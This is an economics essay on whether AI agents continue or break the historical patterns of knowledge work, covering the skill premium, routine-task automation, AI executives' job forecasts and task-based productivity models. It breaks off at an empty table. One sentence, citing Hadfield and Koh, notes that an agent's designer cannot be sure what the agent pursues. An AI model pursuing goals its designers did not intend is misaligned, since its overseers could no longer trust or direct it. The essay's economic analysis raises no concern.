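# AI agents and the knowledge economy: continuation or break?

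## The knowledge economy, and what would count as a break from it

In a knowledge economy, most value comes from what workers know and how they solve problems, rather than from physical effort or materials. Its workers include lawyers, engineers, programmers and managers, along with the clerks and assistants who keep their records. For about half a century, economists have held that computers take over the tasks that follow fixed rules, while educated people do the thinking and scarce expertise is well paid. AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, now do some of the thinking as well. Economists disagree about whether this continues the earlier pattern or breaks from it.

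### Counting knowledge work

The economist Fritz Machlup was the first to measure knowledge in this broad sense. His *Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the US* (1962) defined knowledge as anything that somebody knows, and counted passing it on as producing it. The total therefore included schools, telephone companies and comic-book publishers as well as research laboratories. For 1958 it came to $136.4 billion, almost 29 per cent of gross national product after some adjustments, though Machlup conceded that the exact ratio mattered little. Education made up 44 per cent of the total and research and development only 8. About $25 billion was earnings given up by students and by mothers teaching small children at home, rather than spending.

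The figure still started a literature. In *The Knowledge Economy*, Godin (2008) traces it from Marc Porat's estimate that the "information economy" made up 46 per cent of US output in 1967 to the revival of the concept in the 1990s by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Porat used different accounts, so the gap between 29 and 46 per cent does not measure growth.

Machlup's occupational figures have held up better. Between 1900 and 1959, the share of the US labour force in knowledge-producing occupations tripled. Clerks grew fastest at first, rising from 3 to 14 per cent of the labour force, then managers, and then professional and technical staff. Machlup called this a movement "from manual to mental, and from less to more highly trained labor". Peter Drucker, a writer on management, had expected this shift in 1954. In a passage quoted in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological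 Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), he wrote that new machines would not make human labour superfluous but would require "tremendous numbers of highly skilled and highly trained men".

One reason expertise is well paid may be that know-how sits in particular people, so a client who wants it must buy some of their limited time. Hayek argued in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and that nobody holds all of it. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated "knowing that" something is true from "knowing how" to do it, and Michael Polanyi later used the term tacit knowledge for skill that people have but cannot put into words. Godin places Machlup in this line of thought. IESE Insight's *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs* defines the knowledge economy by its two main inputs, time and expertise. Law firms save both by giving routine problems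 to associates and hard ones to partners, which economists call a knowledge hierarchy.

Knowledge work is not automatically scarce, though, and its growth did not by itself bring better pay. In Machlup's own tables, knowledge workers rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent of US employment between 1940 and 1950, while their share of all employees' income stayed at 29 per cent. Machlup put most of this down to an increase of almost 80 per cent in the number of women doing clerical work, the worst-paid group in the class.

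### The race between education and technology

Economists measure the reward for learning by the skill premium, the extra pay of more educated workers over less educated ones. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described it in 1974 as the outcome of a race. New technology keeps raising employers' demand for educated people, schools and universities keep raising the supply, and the premium rises when demand pulls ahead. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, write the race as a single equation:

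$$\ln\left(\frac{w_S}{w_U}\right) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[D - \ln\left(\frac{L_S}{L_U}\right)\right]$$

The left side is the wage of college-educated workers relative to high-school-educated workers. $L_S/L_U$ is the relative supply of the two groups, $D$ is relative demand, and $\sigma$ measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. The three economists estimate $\sigma$ at about 1.62, so a 10 per cent rise in the relative supply of college workers lowers the premium by about 6 per cent.

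The equation fits the record fairly well. Between 1979 and 1999 relative demand for college workers grew by 4.21 per cent a year and relative supply by 2.28, so the premium grew by (4.21 − 2.28)/1.62, or 1.19 per cent a year. From 1999 to 2017 demand grew by only 2.28 per cent a year and supply by 1.96, so the premium rose by only 0.20 per cent a year. Over the whole period from 1979 to 2017 it went from roughly 49 to 96 per cent. Nobody observes $D$ directly. Autor and colleagues infer it from wages and supply, so it can also include the effects of weaker unions or a lower minimum wage. They still give technology the main role, because individual firms and industries kept shifting towards graduates even as graduates became more expensive.

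The premium has also fallen for long stretches. Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, show that it dropped sharply between 1915 and 1950, moved unevenly until 1980, and was back at its 1915 level by 2005. In the 1920s, the economist Paul Douglas attributed part of the early decline to office machines that reduced the skill needed for clerical work. Goldin and Katz reject that explanation because white-collar pay fell almost as much in occupations where the technology had hardly changed. They give far more weight to the spread of high schools from about 1910, which ended the scarcity of people who could do office work. After 1980, the supply of college-educated workers grew more slowly and the premium rose sharply.

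Growth in demand for college workers slowed from the early 1990s, before AI was seen as a threat to graduates. Autor, Goldin and Katz call this slowdown puzzling. Most of the increase in wage inequality after 2000 occurred among graduates themselves.

### Routine tasks and the middle of the job market

The race describes a correlation between computers and demand for graduates, but it does not explain what computers do that makes graduates worth more. In their 2003 paper, Autor and colleagues looked for the explanation in tasks. A task is a unit of work, such as drafting a contract clause, and a job is the set of tasks that one person does. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Nonroutine tasks are the kind Polanyi described. People can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque without being able to state the rules they use,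 so no programmer could write those rules down. Routine and nonroutine tasks can each be manual or mental, which gives four kinds of task.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Analytic and interactive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers substitute for workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing. Computers make workers more productive. |
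| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers substitute for workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

Bookkeepers and telephone operators were in the top left cell. Earlier office technology had increased the number of such workers, because people had to process the information that large firms produced. Machlup recorded this growth in clerks. Computers also increased the amount of information to process, but they could process it themselves. The falling price of computing pushed down wages for routine work.

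Analysts gained from the same fall in price. Producing most things takes both routine and non-routine tasks, and neither is a good replacement for the other, so cheap calculation and retrieval raised the value of people who could use the results. A lawyer with a comprehensive search of the literature does better legal research, and a manager with timely market information makes better decisions. Educated workers had the advantage in non-routine mental tasks, so demand moved towards them.

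To test the account, the three economists matched US employment data for 1960 to 1998 with the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government handbook of job requirements. On a scale where the 1960 average was 50, the average for non-routine analytic tasks had risen to 59 by 1998 and for non-routine interactive tasks to 62, while routine cognitive tasks had risen a little and then fallen to 44. The shifts were largest in industries that computerised fastest, appeared at every level of education, and were small in the 1960s, before most offices had computers. The economists estimate that these shifts can account for 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college workers between 1970 and 1998. The evidence is correlational, however, and the correlations are not tight. In the simplest comparisons, computer use accounts for at most 12 per cent of the differences between industries.

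Routine tasks were concentrated in middle-skill jobs, and Deming (2015) describes how the labour market "hollowed out" from the 1990s as computers took over those tasks. Autor defines the resulting polarisation as simultaneous growth in high-education, high-wage jobs and in low-education, low-wage ones. Cleaners and cooks kept their work because nobody could program a machine to do it.

Polarisation did not last. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, find that US employment has since declined in both low-paid and middle-paid occupations and grown in highly paid ones. According to excerpts from their work in Conversable Economist's *The Changing US Labor Market* (2024), polarisation was strong from 2000 to 2010, much weaker until 2016, and then stopped. A decline in middle-paid jobs is therefore no longer good evidence that polarisation is continuing.

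The line between routine and non-routine work depended on what computers could be programmed to do, so it could move. The 2003 paper says that non-routine mental tasks "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computers, and that the need for explicit instructions appeared to be a binding constraint "at present". A footnote mentions neural networks, software that learns patterns from examples, as a technology that had so far played little part.

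### Models, agents and the words for using them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. It is a large neural network that developers train on an enormous quantity of text and other data, then adjust towards answers that people rate highly or that fit written principles. The main difference from older office software is that developers do not write out the rules the model follows, so it can attempt a task that nobody knows how to specify. A payroll program does what a programmer specified for each case, and it stops or fails where the specification ends.

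A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, so the person decides every step. An AI agent gets a goal and carries out many steps towards it with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, checking each result before choosing the next step. The same model can run either. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that economists had mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production, whereas an agent can take a general instruction, form its own plan and enter into transactions. Their example is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. They also compare the designer of an agent to an employer with an incomplete contract, because neither can write down everything they want. As a result, the designer cannot be sure what the agent is pursuing.

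Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a paralegal's job has ten equally large tasks and AI could help with six, its exposure is 60 per cent, even if the law firm has never bought an AI product. Automation and augmentation describe actual use. In automation, the AI completes a task at a person's request. In augmentation, the person and the AI work on the task together. A lawyer might have an AI summarise a file and then work through a draft with it, so the terms describe tasks rather than whole jobs. Knowing how the lawyer uses AI is not enough to predict whether the firm will want more lawyers or fewer.

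### Six regularities

The old story contains several claims, and some could hold even if others fail. Three come directly from the history above and concern the division of tasks between machines and people, the skill premium, and the scarcity of expertise.

Another question is what happens to work after machines have taken over part of it. In economics, the displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over people's tasks, and the reinstatement effect is the rise when new tasks appear that people do better. Machlup's sequence of clerks, managers and technical staff suggests how one kind of work can grow as another declines. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argues that automation also supports employment by raising output, and with it the demand for labour.

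The remaining two received less attention because they seemed safe. Beginners in most professions learn by doing the simpler work, and Machlup counted training on the job as part of the nation's education. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, stayed large through a great deal of mechanisation. In Machlup's figures, employees received about 64 per cent of US national income in both 1940 and 1950.

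For each claim, continuation means that the regularity still holds, perhaps at a faster pace. A break means that it fails or reverses.

| Regularity | Continuation would look like | A break would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines take routine tasks and people keep the rest | AI does the work that people can reduce to rules, and workers spend more time on judgement and unfamiliar problems | AI completes non-routine tasks in ordinary work, and people do a shrinking part of them |
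| 2. Technology raises the relative pay of the more skilled | Relative demand for educated workers keeps growing | Relative demand falls, and the skill premium drops without a surge of new graduates |
| 3. Expertise is scarce because it lives in people with limited time | Hard problems still wait for an expert, whose hours set the price | Firms buy expert-level answers in any quantity for the cost of computing |
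| 4. New tasks for people replace lost ones | New kinds of work appear, and people who lose tasks move into them | AI takes the new tasks as well, and demand for labour does not recover |
| 5. Juniors become experts by doing simpler work | Firms keep hiring beginners, perhaps for different simple work, and promote them | AI does the simple work, and firms stop hiring beginners or must train them some other way |
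| 6. Labour keeps a large share of income | The labour share stays near its past range | The labour share falls far below that range and keeps falling |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. Reading scrawled cheques counted as non-routine in 2003, but a machine that can do it only moves the boundary between machine and human work. The first regularity breaks when little is left on the human side. The skill premium was almost flat from 1999 to 2017, so a flat premium today would not be new, and a fall could mean that more people had gone to college. Timing matters most for the fifth regularity, because a drop in the hiring of beginners shows up in the data quickly, but a shortage of experts would appear only years later, when the people who were never hired would have been ready for senior work.

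## What AI company leaders have predicted about jobs

Some of the most specific forecasts of a break come from people who sell AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said it could automate office tasks in as little as a year. Other leaders disagreed from the start, and some who expected rapid change have since reworded their forecasts or admitted a mistake.

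### The statements in order

Amodei made his best-known forecast in May 2025, the week after Anthropic released Claude 4. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent in one to five years. He expected losses in technology, finance, law and consulting. He and others feared that employers would first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally give existing work to agents. Anthropic's data at the time showed people using AI mainly to augment their work, but Amodei expected companies to shift towards automation in "as little as a couple of years or less".

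Amodei said unemployment could be high even while the economy grows. In one scenario he described, doctors can cure cancer, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, and 20 per cent of people have no job.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a narrower forecast in January 2025. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its competitors would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could write code as "a sort of mid-level engineer," according to Axios. He said this would eventually reduce the need for human programmers, but didn't say when.

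Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more optimistic about the long run. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Huang expected some jobs to disappear and others to appear, because companies that become more productive tend to hire.

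Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low wages. He also restated his forecast about entry-level jobs, writing that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1-5 years", according to ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre*. Eight months earlier, Axios had paraphrased him as saying that AI "could wipe out" those jobs. The new forecast was more certain but less definite, since a disrupted job can still employ somebody. Its window of one to five years also began eight months later.

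Suleyman gave the shortest timeline, in February 2026. He expected white-collar tasks, including those of lawyers and accountants, to be "fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, according to *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026).

By May the tone was milder. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this part expands to fill people's time while their output grows about tenfold. Fortune (2026) reports that he cited the Jevons paradox, a nineteenth-century observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase demand for it. He also cited Amdahl's law from computer science, by which the slowest component, in this case the person, limits the speed of a whole system. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than past technologies, so the extra demand might arrive too late for some workers.

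In an interview at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event the same month, Altman said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, and that his "intuitions were just off".

In June the two most alarming forecasters moved in opposite directions. Suleyman said on a podcast that he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete their tasks, not to replace their roles. Amodei argued that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He called for wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, and for a universal basic income. A month later Amodei's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, said he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. McCrory had found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far.

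On 25 November 2026, Puri (2026) reported Amodei's five-year warning in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. The forecast does not appear to be new, since Amodei had already spoken of a "serious employment crisis" to Fox News, in remarks also reported in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*. Five years from Puri's article is November 2031, eighteen months after the deadline Amodei gave Axios.

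### Tasks, jobs and unemployment

Events can prove a forecast wrong only if it gives a quantity, a threshold and a deadline. Several of these statements lack at least one. Amodei's June remark has no number or date, and Altman's admission is about the past. The table shows the forecasts that included a date.

| Forecast | Quantity | Threshold | Deadline | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
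| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Tasks: AI's ability to write code | "A sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | Passed |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Jobs: entry-level white-collar | Half gone | May 2026 to May 2030 | Earliest date passed, latest still open |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment rate | 10 to 20 per cent | May 2026 to May 2030 | Earliest date passed, latest still open |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Tasks: how companies use AI | A shift towards automation, with no figure | About May 2027 | Open |
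| Amodei, January 2026 | Jobs: entry-level white-collar | Half "disrupted" | January 2027 to January 2031 | Window not yet begun |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Tasks: white-collar work | "Fully automated" | February to August 2027 | Open, but reworded in June 2026 |
| McCrory, July 2026 | Unemployment rate | No noticeable rise because of AI | July 2027 | Open |

Only Zuckerberg's deadline has passed completely, and his prediction is hard to check because nobody has defined a "sort of" mid-level engineer. AI has certainly moved in the direction he described. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the October 2026 filing to sell shares in which Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code". However, this evidence comes from a different company, almost a year after the deadline.

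Amodei's forecasts from May 2025 are further from coming true, though they have not failed. US unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rate of 10 per cent would mean roughly 10 million more unemployed, and 20 per cent about 27 million more. The forecast window still had almost four years left when Lichtenberg's headline described McCrory as explaining why Amodei "was wrong". Amodei also said "could" and gave no probability, so an uneventful 2030 would count heavily against the forecast but not strictly refute it.

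One part of that forecast could also come true without the other. Employers could halve entry-level jobs by hiring fewer people, and the graduates who miss out might take other work or stay at university. People count as unemployed in official statistics only if they are looking for work, so the unemployment rate could stay low while the jobs disappeared. The 20 per cent of people without a job in Amodei's scenario is a different measure from the unemployment rate, because students and retired people have no job either.

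Task forecasts are even weaker evidence about employment. Even if AI took over every task that accountants perform today, accounting firms might still employ people to do tasks that do not yet exist. Suleyman's clarification goes beyond the distinction between tasks and jobs, because it describes augmentation rather than the full automation he predicted in February. If AI helps a lawyer complete a task, the lawyer still does part of it.

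These differences blur when the predictions are retold. Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but Mousicos, in an article about leaders softening their claims, writes that he predicted it could wipe out *all* white-collar jobs.

### Why displaced workers might have nowhere to go

Economists typically answer warnings like Amodei's by citing the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. Amodei discusses this objection in his January essay and accepts that earlier inventions eventually led to more employment. "It's possible things will go roughly the same with AI," he writes, "but I would bet pretty strongly against it."

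An economy growing by 10 per cent a year would create plenty of new work, but Amodei doubts that people would do it, because of how AI differs from earlier machines. His prediction therefore does not depend on the amount of work being fixed.

Earlier machines replaced particular skills. A bookkeeper who lost work to a computer could look for a job that used other mental abilities, such as dealing with customers. Frontier models can write, calculate, search documents and program, so they affect many kinds of office work at once. A junior consultant who loses a job to AI would normally consider finance or law, but the same models affect junior staff there too. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha explains the argument that the new jobs that would normally appear are also cognitive work that AI is well placed to do. In the economists' terms, the displacement effect continues while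 the reinstatement effect fails.

AI also improves within each profession. In programming, models went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and Amodei expects the same progression across white-collar work. AI would then displace people in order of general ability, starting with the less able in every field. Retraining would help little, because a new profession does not change how a person's ability compares with the models'.

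The last part of the argument is that AI is improving quickly. In a passage quoted by Lockwood, Amodei describes a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the public's swings between excitement and disappointment. He adds that AI already helps to build its successors and may be only a year or two from building the next generation on its own. Somebody who spends two years training for work that AI cannot do might finish after AI has learned to do it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expects AI to be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues at its past rate.

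The premise that the models are broad is the easiest to accept, since the same product already drafts contracts and writes software. The premise about speed assumes that a trend will continue, which Amodei says "is not certain". The argument also leaves out physical work. A displaced analyst could become a care worker or an electrician, although many people making that move at once would tend to push down pay in those jobs. That outcome would fit his warning about very low wages better than his warning about unemployment.

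The weakest step in the argument is from AI being able to do the work to AI replacing the worker. A model that can do most of an analyst's tasks does not replace the analyst if somebody must still do the rest. Amodei conceded this in May in his remark about the remaining 10 per cent. The remark and the essay can both be right if the remark describes a period when AI still has gaps and people are the bottleneck, and the essay describes a later period when AI has no gaps and is a general substitute. The disagreement is then about how long the gaps will last, and Amodei has given only rough dates for that.

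Amodei's argument could also be hard to test. If AI displaces less able workers first, the most able become relatively scarcer for a time, and the skill premium could rise. That would look like a continuation of the earlier pattern, even though by his account the more able workers would be displaced next.

### The market Anthropic describes to investors

In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was presenting a total addressable market of $30 trillion. Companies selling shares use this figure to estimate the revenue they could earn if they won every possible customer. Makers of office software have usually sold tools that make workers more productive. Anthropic and its competitors argue that their models can do whole pieces of knowledge work, such as drafting a legal document, so they can count the value of that labour in their market. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment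 firm Backed VC, told Fortune that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

Anthropic's share-offering document, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic estimates there that knowledge work worldwide had a value of over $40 trillion in 2025, and it describes its opportunity as expanding that amount. This is a gentler picture than Brunicki's, because if the total value of knowledge work grows, AI companies can earn more without workers necessarily earning less, although workers are not guaranteed a share of the growth.

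Both figures are based on roughly what people charge for knowledge work. AI is attractive because it costs less, so neither figure is a forecast of revenue. If AI did the same work at a twentieth of the price, AI companies would collect a twentieth of the money unless customers bought far more of it.

Current sales are tiny by comparison. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the figure for a year earlier. Parekh gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter alone. Four such quarters would total about $46 billion, or a little over 0.1 per cent of $40 trillion. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, notes that these customers spent less than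 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. If AI did the work at a twentieth of the human price, 0.1 per cent of expenses would pay for work that used to cost 2 per cent, but spending on this scale is still far from replacing half of any large class of employees.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Alarm about jobs can help to sell shares. ION Analytics called the January essay a "terrific sales pitch" and compared Anthropic's revenue target for 2027, then $55 billion, with the size of two markets. The target was almost 9 per cent of expected worldwide spending on AI software, so reaching it would have meant taking business from Microsoft and Alphabet. It was only 0.7 per cent of the global professional services industry, worth about $7.4 trillion. An investor who believes that AI will replace consultants and lawyers therefore sees far more room for growth.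 On 12 February, weeks after the essay, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, about 27 times its annual rate of revenue. The timing fits ION Analytics' suspicion but does not prove it, since revenue growth of roughly tenfold a year could also explain the investment.

Public warnings about AI can also hurt the companies that make them. In the interview with Axios, Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3 per cent on the revenue that AI companies earn each time somebody uses a model, and said this was "not in my economic interest". Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic warns investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The same filing lists job displacement as a risk, but this is little evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks it is, because investors can sue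 a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus.

Reassurance can be just as profitable. Nvidia sells more chips if governments and voters are relaxed about AI. Microsoft sells much of its office software by the user, so it has reason to describe AI as an assistant to its customers' office workers. Huang's consistent position and Suleyman's clarification are therefore no more disinterested than Amodei's warnings. Altman's admission carries somewhat more weight because he conceded an error, though it was also a reassuring message for the bank he was addressing.

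AI company leaders see models before release and can watch AI take over tasks in their own laboratories, so they are worth listening to on what AI will soon be able to do, especially in programming. This access is much less useful for predicting whether a law firm will trust an agent with a client's case, or how many more contracts people will want once contracts are cheap. Altman had as much access to the technology as anyone and still misjudged how fast entry-level jobs would disappear. Amodei and McCrory work at the same company and can draw on the same usage data, yet Amodei warns of unemployment above 10 per cent by 2030 and McCrory expects no noticeable effect by the middle of 2027. They could both be right, but only if most of the rise in unemployment comes in the last three years of Amodei's forecast period.

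## How automating tasks changes output and the demand for labour

In Amodei's scenario, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year while a fifth of people have no job. This is consistent with standard economics, because automation can raise output and reduce the demand for labour at the same time. The balance depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker, and on whether people find new things to do. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain their influential model of this in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019).

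### The task model

Many older models treat technology as something that makes workers or machines more productive at what they already do. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead treat production as a set of tasks, and allow the division of those tasks between people and machines to change. They rank the tasks by how large an advantage people have over machines. In an accountancy firm, adding up invoices would rank near the bottom and calming an angry client near the top.

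The line runs from $N-1$ to $N$, so its length is always one. Machines can do every task up to a point $I$, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. For each task up to $I$, the firm uses a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Where wages are low, a firm may therefore keep people on work that a machine could do.

Suppose that machines are cheaper wherever they can do the work, and that every task receives the same share of spending. People then do a fraction $N-I$ of the tasks and receive the same fraction of income. If $L$ workers each earn a wage $W$ and the economy produces output $Y$, total pay is:

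$$WL = (N-I)\,Y$$

Total pay is a convenient measure of the demand for labour. A small change in it is the sum of three effects:

$$\Delta \ln(WL) = \underbrace{\Delta \ln Y}_{\text{productivity}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{\Delta I}{N-I}}_{\text{displacement}} \; + \; \underbrace{\frac{\Delta N}{N-I}}_{\text{reinstatement}}$$

The productivity effect is the rise in output. An accountancy firm that uses software to process invoices can charge less, and its clients may spend the savings on more advice or at a restaurant, which creates more work for advisers or restaurant staff. Displacement corresponds to a rise in $I$, and reinstatement to a rise in $N$, for example when auditing the invoice software becomes a new task for people.

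Some improvements in AI displace no labour. If a new model replaces an older program in a task that was already automated, $I$ does not change but output still rises.

Using this framework, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced the demand for labour in the US by about 0.5 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced demand by about 0.7 per cent a year, reinstatement raised it by only half as much, and productivity grew more slowly. They infer both effects from changes in labour's share of income within industries, because nobody records tasks as they appear and disappear. Some of what they count as displacement could therefore have other causes, such as weaker unions. Even so, the fourth regularity, that new tasks replace lost ones, seems to have weakened well before frontier models existed.

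### Why slightly better machines do the most harm

The size of the displacement effect depends on how many tasks machines take over. The productivity effect also depends on how much firms save on each one. In the simple version of the model, automating a small range of tasks $\Delta I$ raises output by:

$$\Delta \ln Y = \Delta I \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{cost with a worker}}{\text{cost with a machine}}\right)$$

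If the two costs are almost equal, the logarithm is close to zero. The firm still switches to the machine because it saves a little, but output barely rises. Workers lose the task, and there is hardly any extra spending to create work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". Automated telephone menus are an example.

The table applies both formulas to an economy in which people do 60 per cent of tasks and machines take over another 1 per cent of all tasks.

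| Cost of the machine, relative to the worker | Productivity effect | Displacement effect | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.1% | −1.7% | −1.6% |
| 50% | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |
| 19% | +1.7% | −1.7% | 0 |
| 5% | +3.0% | −1.7% | +1.3% |

Workers as a group gain only if the machine is more than five times cheaper. AI agents might be far more than five times cheaper, because the computing time for a draft contract costs much less than a lawyer's hours. Mistakes narrow the gap, however, since a contract that fails in court can be very expensive. Having people check the output also narrows it, although this creates work for them.

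The table holds the amount of capital fixed, which makes the losses look more permanent than they need be. Automation raises the return on machines, so firms invest in more of them, and the extra capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In the simplest version of the model, if investment continues until the return is back at its old level, wages end up higher than before automation, even with a so-so technology, though labour's share of income stays lower. The speed of automation therefore matters as well as its extent. It also matters which workers lose their jobs. The model treats workers as interchangeable, but a paralegal who loses a job gains little from higher wages for electricians. Wages also do not recover this way if no human tasks remain, since $N-I$ is then zero.

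### From cost savings to growth

The model also gives a rule for how much AI adds to the economy as a whole. Economists measure this by total factor productivity, the amount of output from a given quantity of labour and capital. Its growth is approximately:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of costs in affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 20 per cent, and those tasks account for 5 per cent of all costs, total costs fall by 1 per cent. The economy can then produce about 1 per cent more with the same resources. This calculation uses a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978.

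The rule uses shares of costs, so counting tasks can mislead. Anthropic (2026) compared the two measures using conversations with its model Claude. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in the conversations, but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of their working day. For microbiologists, Claude covers half of the tasks but not the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of their time. AI could therefore save a larger share of the wage bill for data entry workers than for microbiologists, even though it covers a smaller share of their tasks.

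Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the rule to estimate what AI would add to US productivity over ten years. He first circulated the paper in 2024, and its inputs come from the early period of chatbots:

- About 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by pay, were exposed to AI, according to ratings that researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania made in 2023.
- Firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of the exposed tasks within ten years. Acemoglu took this figure from a study of computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of tasks.
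- AI saved 27 per cent of labour costs, the average from experiments with customer-support staff and professional writers. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total saving is 14.4 per cent.

The result is small:

$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66 per cent over a decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. He explained the estimate for general readers in Fortune (2024) and argued that doctors would need much more reliable AI than "gimmicks such as large language models that can write Shakespearean sonnets".

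The 23 per cent is the easiest input to challenge. A company that wanted a computer to inspect its products had to pay for a system built for that purpose, and for a small firm this often cost more than the inspector. A general-purpose model needs much less custom work. If firms eventually use AI for all the exposed tasks, the calculation becomes:

$$0.20 \times 0.144 \approx 0.029$$

This gives 2.9 per cent over ten years, more than four times the original estimate, without any improvement in AI's performance on each task.

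Performance has improved a great deal, though. In Acemoglu's customer-support experiment, software suggested replies to the person doing the job, whereas agents now carry out whole assignments. Anthropic estimates that in November 2025 Claude succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours, when businesses sent the tasks from their own software with no back-and-forth. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that sample. Claude also had high success rates on radiologists' two main tasks, interpreting images and writing reports. Acemoglu thought language models were too unreliable to help with this kind of medical work. Claude itself judged success from the transcripts, so these rates are weaker evidence than a clinical trial.

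Other parts of the estimate have held up better. AI still has to be worth adopting before it saves anybody money, and physical work accounts for a large part of the economy's costs. The rule also makes very fast growth look difficult. An economy growing by 10 per cent a year becomes about 2.6 times as large in a decade. To achieve this with the same labour and capital, it would have to cut the cost of each unit of output by 61 per cent. If tasks were still needed in the same proportions, AI would have to do tasks that now make up 61 per cent of all costs, at no cost. Exposure of 20 per cent cannot produce that, so Amodei's growth scenario needs much broader automation, a great deal of new capital, or discoveries that create new products. A calculation of savings on existing tasks leaves out such products.

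### Later estimates

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's framework using their own reading of the evidence. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. The highest estimate is almost eighteen times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the inputs.

Anthropic's estimate, published in January 2026, is based on a million conversations with Claude from November 2025. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person alone and how long it took with AI. Tasks that required a high-school education went about 9 times faster with AI, and those that required a college degree about 12 times faster. Those speeds correspond to time savings of around 90 per cent, compared with the 27 per cent that Acemoglu took from experiments. Anthropic calculated that widespread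 use of AI at this level would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, for ten years.

Labour productivity usually grows faster than total factor productivity because firms add capital as output rises. If labour receives 60 per cent of income, dividing Acemoglu's figures by 0.6 makes them roughly comparable with Anthropic's.

| Estimate | Added to annual growth in output per hour |
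|---|---|
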